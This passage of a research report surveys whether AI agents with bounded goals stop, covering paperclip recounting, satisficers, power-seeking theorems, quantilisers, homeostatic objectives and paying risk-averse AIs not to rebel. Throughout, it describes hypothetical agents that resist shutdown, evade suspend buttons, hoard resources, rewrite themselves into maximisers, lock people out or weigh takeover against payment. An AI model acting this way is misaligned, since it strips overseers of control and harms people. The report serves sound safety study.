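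A consequentialist reader objected that an AI that plays fair would lose to one that does whatever works. Grietzer partly addresses this by counting a virtue as viable only if acting on it can roughly keep pace with pursuing the result directly in ordinary circumstances. Whether any virtue meets that standard among competing AI systems is an empirical question, and neither he nor Ngo offers data on it. The same reader asked who would want an honest AI that ignored consequences in charge of aviation safety, where the point is to prevent crashes. Someone answered that a superintelligent calculator with that sole objective would destroy every plane and everyone able to build one. The reader called that a caricature. But "no crashes" is a satiable objective, with a best possible score of zero, and the reply illustrates that a limit on the objective doesn't limit the means used to reach it.

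Ngo acknowledges the main drawback of his proposal. Virtues leave an AI more room to decide how to act, so developers find it harder to tell whether training has succeeded. Anyone can count ten chairs, but judging whether an agent was kind in a situation its trainers never foresaw requires looking closely at what it did and why. Ngo accepts this drawback because he expects capable AI systems to have that much room anyway.

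## Does an agent with an attainable goal stop once it has attained it?

A workshop that has counted ten finished chairs may have miscounted, or one of the chairs may have a cracked leg. A *maximiser*, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, therefore has a reason to keep working. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probability. Even a tiny chance of having fallen short lowers it, and anything that reduces that chance raises it. The objective is still satiable, but the agent can nearly always do something to make it more likely that it has ten chairs.

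### A million paperclips and a full cauldron

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI, far more capable than people, that uses up the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. He argues that the AI may not stop even if it is asked for only a million. A reasonable AI never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again always has a higher expected utility than halting. The AI might then keep building equipment to help it check, which Bostrom calls an example of *infrastructure profusion*. The argument works just as well with a target of ten paperclips, the number used in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on the book.

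Bostrom allows for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation, or if its final goal also penalises plans with very wide effects. In an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, he writes that an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so" (quoted in *A Little Puzzle about Termination*).

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to direct very capable AI, told a similar story in a 2017 talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring after the cauldron overflows. Soares imagines that Mickey has programmed the broom to look for actions with a high expected score, where the score depends on whether the cauldron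 is full. Extra buckets don't raise the broom's score. But if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to push the probability higher. It may fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. This happens even if the broom only looks for the best action it can find in the time it has, rather than the best possible one.

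Soares says that maximising expected utility makes the broom's goal open-ended. In this report's terms, the broom's objective is still satiable, but its probability of success rises towards 1 without reaching it, like n/(n + 1). He also blames the flood on what Mickey left out of the score. If the score had included a dry floor, the broom would have had a reason to stop pouring.

Soares adds that a system with a limited task may contain parts with their own goals, such as a part that keeps reducing the system's memory use. That part could continue after the task was complete, like the delivery robot that had learned to keep its map up to date for its own sake.

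### What a recount is worth

The agent's behaviour depends on what it gives up by checking and how much checking helps, but neither story specifies these. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it has made its million paperclips and 0 otherwise. After the first count, it thinks there is a 1% chance that it has made too few. Each recount has a 90% chance of finding and repairing any remaining shortfall.

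| | Chance of a shortfall afterwards | Gain | Gain if each recount costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 0.01 | | |
| First recount | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Second recount | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| Third recount | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

If recounts carry no penalty, every one is worth making and the agent never stops. If each one subtracts 0.001 from its utility, the agent recounts once and stops, accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is short. A small penalty is enough because the gains shrink so quickly that all possible recounts together would add only 0.01 to its expected utility. Even with a penalty a hundredth as large, the agent would stop after three recounts.

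The effect of the penalty depends on how much the agent values the goal. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 1, a penalty of 0.001 would allow four recounts. To set the penalty, developers would need to know how much the agent values the goal, which is hard to find out for a system that learned its objective in training.

A recount helps the agent only if it can repair a shortfall. Suppose the paperclip machine has broken down for good, so the agent can count but can't make any more. A perfect recount would have a 99% chance of showing success and a 1% chance of showing failure. The expected utility is 0.99 whether the agent counts or not. So *Superintelligence 12* is too quick to claim that trying to become more certain is always more valuable to the agent than stopping.

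This is also why a deadline can end the checking. If only the paperclips in the box at six o'clock count, a recount at seven can't change the result. But before six, an agent with no penalty for using resources would use as many as it could.

Recounting reduces doubt about random errors but not about errors that repeat in every count. Suppose 0.8 percentage points of the original 1% come from random slips, and the other 0.2 from a faulty camera that makes the same mistake every time. Three recounts would reduce the first part to 0.0008 points but leave the second unchanged. The agent could then gain far more from a new camera than from further counting. With a new camera installed, it might start to doubt its memory, or the software that reads the images. The doubts that remain after easy checks take more resources to resolve, so an agent that started by counting paperclips could end up building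 laboratories to check its count.

Penalizing recounts alone would not be enough. After one recount, a town-sized laboratory that removed all remaining doubt would still be worth 0.001 to the agent. If the agent were penalized for the time it took but not for the land, steel and electricity it used, it might well build the laboratory. The penalty has to cover everything the agent could use, and for other people's property it has to reflect what the owners would lose. Setting such a penalty is a large part of the problem that a finite target seemed to avoid.

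### Guarding what it has made

An agent may also have to protect its result. Suppose the workshop's objective is to have ten chairs in its showroom 1,000 days from now, and it cannot replace a stolen chair. If the chance of a theft is 1 in 1,000 each night, there is about a 37% chance that all ten chairs will still be there. A lock that reduced the nightly risk to 1 in 10,000 would raise this to about 90%. The lock adds more than 0.5 to the agent's expected utility, whereas endless recounting added at most 0.01. If the objective were only to deliver ten chairs at some point, the lock would add nothing once the customer had them.

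The same reasoning applies to being switched off. An agent that expects to guard the chairs for years loses a lot if someone shuts it down, while an agent that only wants to recount its paperclips loses very little. But if resisting has no downside, a maximiser will resist to avoid even a small loss.

Soares considers whether Mickey could fix this by giving the broom a suspend button. If the broom scores points for filling the cauldron before someone presses the button and for being suspended afterwards, it has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. Mickey could instead adjust the score so that the broom expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Soares says this is equivalent to having the broom treat the chance of a press as zero. The broom would not tamper with the button, but it would have no reason to stop someone from deleting the code that makes the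 button work, or to avoid building helpers that ignore the button. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that avoided all of these problems.

### How little there is to gain

Bounded goals also have defenders. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AI with access to a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip. The essay argues that the AI would have little reason to subjugate humanity, even if it could, because it could just use the factory. Conquest would gain it at most the value of one paperclip, whereas the reward under an open-ended goal could be almost as large as the universe.

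In the recounting example, once the agent is 99% sure of success, taking over the world can raise its probability of success by at most 0.01. After three recounts, it can add at most 0.00001. But people might fight back and destroy the paperclips, or the agent might break something. If the chance of losing everything that way is greater than 1 in 100,000, the agent does better by stopping after the third recount, even if no one has given it a penalty for continuing.

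This is a good argument against expecting a paperclip counter to start a war, but a weaker one against expecting it to take actions that carry almost no risk to the goal, such as quietly using a million idle computers to check the count. A more capable agent would have more such actions to choose from. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, recommends goals that are bounded in space and time and "can be satisfied by bounded efforts". A goal of making a finite number of paperclips doesn't meet that condition on its own.

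### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

An agent might stop sooner if it didn't maximise. A *satisficer* accepts any option that reaches a set level. But in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might not remain one. His example is an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

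His argument runs as follows:

1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one.
2. So expected utility is at least as high if a maximiser is at work as it would be with a satisficer in its place.
3. So a satisficer with a plan for reaching its target could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the plan to that.
4. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier way to reach the target.

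Armstrong concludes that people should treat satisficers as no less dangerous than maximisers, unless their designers have found a very good way to prevent them from becoming maximisers. He makes an exception for cases where other agents would punish a satisficer for being a maximiser.

The word "want" in his title is stronger than these steps justify. A satisficer has no preference between two options that both reach its target, so the argument shows that it would accept becoming a maximiser, not that it would prefer to. One reader asked whether a satisficer that already expected to reach its target wouldn't be content to remain one. The reply was that becoming a maximiser would be enough to meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not be.

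A commenter called BruceyB described a case where such an agent does not stop. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target, so her expected number is half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and could expect half of 8 plus half of 10, or 9. Sally can therefore raise her expected number to her target only by rewriting herself before the coin toss so that she would turn down the 9 too.

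BruceyB admits that the case is contrived. It also depends on Sally making each decision separately. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the first prize. It would then expect 9 paperclips without rewriting itself, and it could still use its old rule to choose among strategies that reach the target. Sally could also make one small change to herself, a rule to turn down the first offer on game shows, so her problem gives her a reason to commit herself but not to maximise everything from then on.

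### Where the cap goes

Much of the disagreement in the comments comes from two ways of defining a satisficer. Let *n* be the number of paperclips and E the expected value. Armstrong's satisficer scores each option by its expected number of paperclips, capped at 9, which is min(E[n], 9). A commenter suggested that it would be more natural to cap the number of paperclips at 9 in each possible result and then take the average, which gives E[min(n, 9)].

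| Option | E[n] | min(E[n], 9) | E[min(n, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 paperclips with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

If the cap applies to the average number of paperclips an agent expects, the agent is indifferent between nine paperclips in a box and a gamble that will almost certainly fail but could yield a vast number. It takes the nine if the cap instead applies to the number in each possible outcome, before averaging. It then also has a reason not to hand its work to a maximiser that values every paperclip equally, because that maximiser would take the gamble.

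However, an agent that maximises E[min(n, 9)], with the cap inside the expectation, is still maximising a bounded utility function, so it goes on checking like Bostrom's paperclip machine. Armstrong contrasts his satisficer with such a bounded maximiser, which obsessively counts what it already has. His satisficer can stop at 90% confidence, but it may accept reckless plans or a rewrite of itself.

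Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that they were arguing about the meaning of "maximiser", since the agent is a maximiser from the start under one definition and tends to become one under the other. The critic had also suggested an objective that gives a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this objective would have a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because overshooting the range would reduce its score to 0.

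Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself could leave something else running. Several commenters noted that an easy way to get nine paperclips might be to build a machine that gathers resources and makes as many as it can. The satisficer would meet its target, but the machine would carry on. Requiring the agent to stay satisfied doesn't obviously help either. One commenter tried to define an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the target, and found that once it reached the target, it would blind itself or switch itself off so that it couldn't learn anything that lowered its expected utility.

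### Counting the outcomes

Armstrong's definition doesn't specify which option a satisficer takes when several are good enough. In Alex Turner's version, the satisficer picks one of them at random, with equal probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem that covers such satisficers, as well as maximisers and several other designs. An earlier theorem by Turner and others covered only agents that choose optimally.

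Their starting example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three final outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in one of the six possible orders. The last column below adds a satisficer with a threshold of 5.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | A maximiser picks | A satisficer picks at random from |
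|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | ghost, cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | ghost, apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | ghost, cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | ghost, apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | cherry, apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | cherry, apple |

The maximiser picks death under two of the six orders and survival under the other four, so its average chance of death is one third. The satisficer has an even chance of death under four orders and no chance under the other two, so its average is also one third. Raising its threshold to 10 or lowering it to 0 doesn't change this average. The average is the same however ambitious the agent is, because one of the three outcomes requires Pac-Man to die and the other two require him to live.

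Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. An agent that always walks into the ghost, whatever its utilities, is not retargetable. The theorem compares a small set of outcomes, such as death, with a larger set, such as survival. It applies when every setting that makes the agent favour the small set can be rearranged in *n* ways that make it favour the larger one. The rearranged settings must all be allowed for the agent and different from one another. Then, among the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2.

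In the paper's sense, an agent seeks power when it moves to states from which it could do well by a wide range of reward functions. Staying active, keeping its options open and having more resources usually increase an agent's power because they let it reach more outcomes. This definition includes behaviour as mild as Pac-Man staying alive.

The theorem is about which option an agent picks, but it can also apply to stopping. Suppose a satisficer can halt after building ten chairs or continue in 99 different ways, all of which also leave it with ten chairs. If all 100 options are good enough and it picks one at random, it halts one time in 100. Its objective favors neither halting nor continuing, but there are more ways to continue. Requiring it to halt whenever halting is good enough would reverse the result, and designers have tried more elaborate decision rules for the same purpose.

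### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem counts possible settings of a system's utility function, but developers don't choose a setting at random. A developer who wants a system to make ten chairs and then stop can choose one of the rare settings that favour stopping. The theorem would still matter if training often missed the intended setting and produced something like a random rearrangement of it. Turner and Tadepalli don't show that training errors are like this.

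A trained system's behavior also depends a lot on how good its training is. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that picked the final screen with the highest reward would leave the room under most reward functions. But DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave, so no change to the rewards for keys or swords could redirect it to the other rooms. An algorithm that explores better can find the sword in another room, and swapping the rewards for the key and the sword can then send it there.

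Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world. They label part of this as speculation. The inference requires that training gives an agent internal goals, that the agent pursues them using its own model of the world, and that different rewards lead to different goals. Turner has also argued that a trained system need not pursue reward, which makes the connection less direct. The paper cites that argument in a footnote. In his post of the same title as the paper, Turner writes that the results cover agents trained by reinforcement learning only "under certain modeling assumptions".

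The paper also lists cases where its results don't apply or shouldn't worry anyone. An agent's decisions may not be retargetable, or may be retargetable only over immediate actions, not final outcomes. The agent may also seek power on behalf of people who want it to, as when a mapmaking robot avoids accidents that would disable it.

### From useful to worth doing

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to a step in many arguments about power-seeking, from the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goal to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He then distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control. Most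 people want to be paid, but very few want to rule the world. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that an agent will pursue that much power.

His distinction fits the endless recount well. Another count would always help the agent achieve its goal, but an agent that also cared about finishing its other work, or about leaving other people's computers alone, would have a reason not to count again. Bostrom's machine and Soares's broom have no such reason because the stories give each of them a single objective, so anything useful for that objective is worth doing to them.

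Thorstad doubts that very capable systems would receive their goals in such a bare form. He told GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and said its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

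Soares had answered a version of this point in 2017. He said that a system can learn what people mean and what they would object to without any of that knowledge becoming part of its objective. An answer in a conversation shows that GPT-4o knows what people would find monstrous, and Soares would accept that. But it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do with a long task, spare resources and no one watching. Only experiments with trained models can settle that question.

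## Which decision rules make an agent settle for enough?

To make an agent settle for enough, researchers can change its objective or the rule it uses to choose. The economist Herbert Simon changed the rule in the 1950s. He wanted models of rational choice that suited the limited information and computing power of real organisms. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) recounts that he proposed judging a result by whether it reaches a threshold. He later called this "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with a model of an animal looking for food.

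Simon was worried about the effort of searching for the best option, not about agents that do too much. His idea does not specify what the agent does when no option is good enough, or whether it may go far beyond enough. The designs below differ on both points.

### Searching until something is good enough

Researchers often study satisficing with a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines whose payout rates the agent doesn't know. A maximiser looks for the machine with the highest rate, while a satisficer looks for any machine whose rate is above a set level. Reverdy and colleagues also specify how confident the agent must be that its machine is good enough. An agent that accepts 95% confidence can stop testing after a finite number of plays, but one that requires certainty has to keep testing, like the paperclip machine that keeps recounting its paperclips.

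*Risk-sensitive satisficing* is a rule that scores each machine by multiplying the number of plays so far by the gap between its average payout and the set level. The agent then plays the machine with the highest score. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give this example:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays so far | 7 | 2 |
| Average payout | 0.4 | 0.6 |
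| Score if the level is 0.7 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Score if the level is 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

When the level is 0.7, neither machine is good enough, and the agent tries B because it knows less about B. When the level is 0.3, both are good enough, and the agent stays with A because A has a longer record, even though B has paid more so far.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if any machine pays above the level on average, the agent eventually plays only machines that do. Each play of a machine below the level lowers that machine's score on average. If the agent kept returning to such machines, their scores would fall without limit, and it would have to try a machine above the level. That machine's score rises on average with each play, so it eventually stays ahead. If the level lies between the rates of the two best machines, only the best one is good enough, so satisficing is the same as maximising.

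The proof doesn't apply when the level is higher than any machine can pay. Suppose machine A pays 0.4 on average, machine B pays 0.6, and the level is 1. Each play lowers A's score by 0.6 or B's by 0.4 on average, and the agent always picks the machine that has lost less so far. It therefore keeps playing the worse machine 40% of the time. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated this problem 1,000 times with eight machines and a level of 1. The agent's exploration never settled, and its losses compared with playing the best machine grew linearly.

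Shinriki and colleagues reduced these losses by letting the agent lower its level as evidence came in. If the averages in the two-machine example held steady, their formula would lower the level to about 0.76 after ten plays of the worse machine and to about 0.60 after fifty. This works well for slot machines, but a user might not want an assistant that can lower its own level, because it might decide that eleven passing tests out of twelve were enough.

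The rule also makes an agent more willing to take risks when it is below its level. Shinriki and colleagues note that animals short of food tend to prefer variable food sources, while well-fed ones prefer reliable sources. If a designer sets the level too high, the agent may therefore be both restless and prone to taking risks.

### Passing an interval from step to step

Simon's threshold sets a minimum but no maximum, so a satisficer that needs ten chairs can accept a plan that produces a million. An *aspiration-based agent* aims for a range instead. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that keeps the agent's expected totals within a set of acceptable values. When the agent tracks only one quantity, this set is an interval.

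Suppose a workshop agent should make between 9 and 11 chairs on average. It first works backwards from the end of the job to find the range of expected totals it could still achieve after each action.

| First action | Expected totals still possible | Interval if the agent takes this action |
|---|---|---|
| Build by hand | 8 to 12 | 9 to 11 |
| Take the day off | 0 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Start the big machine | 14 to 40 | 14 to 16 |

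The agent can pick a candidate action by any method. If it picks building by hand, its interval already fits. If it picks the day off, it has to shift the interval down to between 4 and 6, and then compensate with the big machine, whose interval is too high. It tosses a coin between the two actions, so their intervals average out to between 9 and 11. If an interval is too wide for an action's range, the agent also shrinks it.

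After the agent acts, it adjusts its interval to how chance turned out. Suppose it builds by hand, and the wood is equally likely to be good, allowing 10 to 16 chairs, or poor, allowing 6 to 8. On average, building by hand allows 8 to 12 chairs, and the middle of the agent's interval, 10, is halfway up that range. The agent therefore aims halfway up the range in each case, at 13 chairs with good wood and 7 with poor. Its new interval is 12 to 14 with good wood or 6 to 8 with poor, which still averages 9 to 11. It then chooses its next action in the same way.

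Dima and colleagues prove that if the original interval is achievable, the expected total will fall inside it. The aspiration also gives the agent no reason to keep recounting, because it sets a range for the expected total rather than requiring the highest possible chance of success.

A satisficer is the special case where the interval reaches the highest possible total, here 40. Even an agent that starts this way may later adopt intervals that end below the maximum, because the algorithm shifts and shrinks them. The upper limit also gives the agent a reason not to become a maximiser, as the range of 8 to 11 paperclips did in the debate over Armstrong's argument.

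The same method works for several quantities at once. One example in the paper is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The user builds any trade-offs into the acceptable set, and the agent never combines the quantities into a single score.

Since many actions usually satisfy the aspiration, designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them. Dima and colleagues suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, and staying close to how people do the task. They recommend using these criteria to weight a random choice rather than fully optimising any of them. They also argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument casts doubt on this, because if most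 adequate actions keep the agent running or bring it more resources, a random choice will usually do so too. The safety of the design therefore depends mostly on the added criteria.

The guarantee's main weakness is that it covers only the average. A customer who orders ten chairs from this workshop may get 13 or 7. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable. Users can also set aspirations for probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of a good result and at most a 1% chance of a bad one. The algorithm also needs a complete model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. Early experiments with a single quantity suggest that an agent could learn what it needs by trial and error, but a workshop is far more complicated than any world in which the guarantee has been proved.

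### Staying close to what people already do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a rule that limits how far an agent can depart from familiar behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantiliser*, starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the plans human traders would choose and how often they would choose them. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, with each plan's chance proportional to how often traders would choose it.

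Suppose human traders choose among four plans:

| Plan | How often people choose it | Profit | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money in savings | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| Research companies carefully | 9.9% | 8 | 0 |
| Trigger a crash and profit from it | 0.1% | 20 | 100 |

A quantiliser that counts only profit would behave as follows:

| *q* | Chance of triggering a crash | Expected profit | Expected harm |
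|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy people) | 0.1% | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 20 | 100 |

With *q* at 0.1, the agent earns more than twice as much as people do and causes a crash one time in a hundred. Reducing *q* to 0.01 adds little profit but makes the harm ten times larger.

The rule limits expected harm even if no one has told the agent what counts as harm. Let P(a) be the probability that people choose action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative.

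1. The quantiliser keeps only a fraction *q* of the base distribution and scales it up to a total of 1. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, and Q(a) ≤ P(a)/*q*.
2. Multiplying both sides by the harm gives Q(a)h(a) ≤ P(a)h(a)/*q*.
3. Adding this up over all actions gives expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under P)/*q*.

In the example, the harm reaches this limit exactly because the only harmful plan is also the most profitable.

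The same limit applies to endless checking. If one person in 100,000 would build a laboratory to check a paperclip count, a quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 would do so at most one time in 10,000.

However, the limit is only as good as the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilisers in their analysis of power-seeking, using a base distribution that gives every option the same probability. That distribution doesn't reflect which actions people consider acceptable, so it puts most of its probability on gathering resources whenever most of the options involve doing so.

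How much a quantiliser can raise the risk of disaster also depends on whether it chooses whole plans or individual steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and people take each one independently once in 1,000 times, so they cause the disaster once in a billion times. A quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 that chooses whole plans could cause it up to ten times as often. If it chooses each step separately, each step can become up to ten times as likely, and the disaster up to a thousand times as likely.

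*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, finds quantilisers appealing because designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. But it notes that developers can keep adjusting *q* for better performance until the system fails, possibly without warning, and that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep the same rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. The limit offers some protection, because a quantiliser is unlikely to build a maximiser if people in its position almost never would. This protection would be weaker for an agent whose job is to write AI software.

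There is no established way to train a quantiliser. One of the researchers behind a proposal for risk-averse AI at Forethought, a research organisation, called this an open problem in reply to a reader who mentioned the design.

### Penalizing too much as well as too little

Unlike a quantiliser, an agent with a *homeostatic* objective has a level that counts as enough for each quantity it looks after. The name comes from the way a body keeps its temperature, salt and sugar within narrow limits, where an excess can be as dangerous as a shortage. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues have proposed such objectives for AI.

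Suppose an agent controls a greenhouse with set points of 22 degrees and 60% humidity. The greenhouse is at 18 degrees and 60% humidity, and each degree of heating lowers the humidity by 2 percentage points. The designer treats an error of one degree as equal to an error of 2 percentage points of humidity. The table compares scoring the result by the sum of the errors with scoring it by the sum of their squares.

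| Heating | Temperature | Humidity | Minus the sum of errors | Minus the sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 60% | −4 | −16 |
| 2 degrees | 20 | 56% | −4 | −8 |
| 4 degrees | 22 | 52% | −4 | −16 |
| 8 degrees | 26 | 44% | −12 | −80 |

Under either score, heating the greenhouse to 26 degrees is worse than doing nothing. But the scores handle the conflict between the set points differently. Adding up the errors makes the agent indifferent between the first three options, so it might meet one set point exactly and ignore the other. Squaring the errors penalizes large ones much more heavily, so the agent compromises at 20 degrees and 56%.

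Squaring the error also penalizes swings in temperature. A greenhouse that spends half its time at 2 degrees and half at 42 averages 22 degrees. An agent that aspires only to an average of 22 would accept that, but the squared error averages 400. In general, the expected squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the temperature.

This gives the agent a reason to make its surroundings predictable. Visitors who open the door let in cold air, so the agent would do better by locking them out. Like the agent guarding its chairs, it may also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

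Conflicting set points create another problem. The objective is satiable in principle, but the best score available in the greenhouse is −8, so the agent always has a reason to look for a way around the conflict. Buying a humidifier would be sensible, but a more capable agent might find more drastic solutions. The designer can avoid this by accepting any temperature from 20 to 24 degrees and any humidity from 56% to 64%. Two degrees of heating would then meet both targets and leave nothing to improve.

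A designer can also add a set point for the agent's own electricity use or savings, which penalizes the agent for hoarding. But each new set point can conflict with the others, and the agent still ignores anything that has no set point.

### Making each extra unit count for less

Another approach leaves the agent wanting more but makes each additional amount matter less. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon proposed risk-averse preferences as an AI safety technique in 2011. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 9 units of some resource and a gamble with an 80% chance of a million units and a 20% chance of nothing.

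| Option | Utility x | Utility x/(x + 1) | Utility x/(x + 1), if the agent already has 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 units for certain | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9990 |
| 80% chance of a million | 800,000 | 0.799999 | 0.9998 |

As with the coin toss for a thousand chairs, the agent with linear utility takes the gamble and the one with x/(x + 1) takes the sure amount. But the last column shows that the second agent takes the gamble once it already has 1,000 units. A designer who relied on this function would get an agent that became more willing to gamble as its resources grew.

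Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends a function without this problem, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where *w* is the agent's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is. Extra starting wealth multiplies the gap between 1 and the utility of every result by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The agent therefore makes the same choices however rich it is.

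Thornley and MacAskill want developers to be able to pay AI systems not to rebel, even if training has given them the wrong goals. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and will be left with nothing if it fails. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it if it cooperates. A risk-neutral AI would cooperate only for about 98% of the universe, since 0.50/0.51 is about 0.98. A risk-averse AI with α at 0.01 and wealth in dollars would cooperate for any payment *x* that satisfies 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5. That means x > 100 ln 51, so $394 is enough. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

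The AI could want paperclips rather than resources for their own sake, as long as it treats the resources for making them as having diminishing value. Its degree of risk aversion, α, can also vary a great deal. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment rises to about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be worth paying for the work of a very capable AI. If α is too large, the AI prefers small, safe thefts to its wages. With α at 1, for example, it would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of receiving $394.

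No payment will stop an AI from rebelling if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. If it thinks a takeover has a 99% chance of success and people have a 95% chance of keeping their promise, it will prefer rebelling to even an unlimited offer. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect less powerful systems to come first, and hope to pay those systems to reveal any wrong goals and help with safety research.

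Risk aversion also does not stop an agent from checking its work endlessly. Diminishing returns can make an agent give up more to be surer that it has finished, although a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that they were necessary to prevent an AI from using up the world's resources in this way. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting $394 and can raise that chance to 99.9% by giving up some of the money. A risk-neutral agent would give up at most about $3.55, while a risk-averse agent with α at 0.01 would give up as much as about $37 because its last dollars are worth little to it.

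The same preference for certainty could make an agent refuse useful instructions. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. Such an AI might reject a plan that would almost certainly help people greatly if the plan carried a tiny risk of a terrible future. They therefore advise against giving an AI this kind of risk aversion if its only goal is to maximise welfare. Like the greenhouse agent, a risk-averse AI might also seek control to make the future less variable, but Thornley and MacAskill calculate that paying it slightly more would outweigh this motive.

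In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research defends a related policy, which is to satisfy those of an AI's preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Developers could, for example, offer the AI points in a score they control. Forethought rejects paying AI systems in points instead of real resources, because an AI that cares about points may also care about paperclips, and giving it all the points it wants would not remove its reason to seize resources for paperclips.

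### Training a model to prefer the safe option

Developers would have to train risk aversion into a language model. Thornley and MacAskill think this is easier than training a model to follow instructions well, because a developer can calculate which of two gambles the model should choose. One of their suggestions is to offer a model gambles with real money, such as a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, reward the choice that fits the intended utility function, and let the model spend what it wins. But developers can safely offer only small stakes in training, and the model would need to stay risk-averse when it could gain far more.

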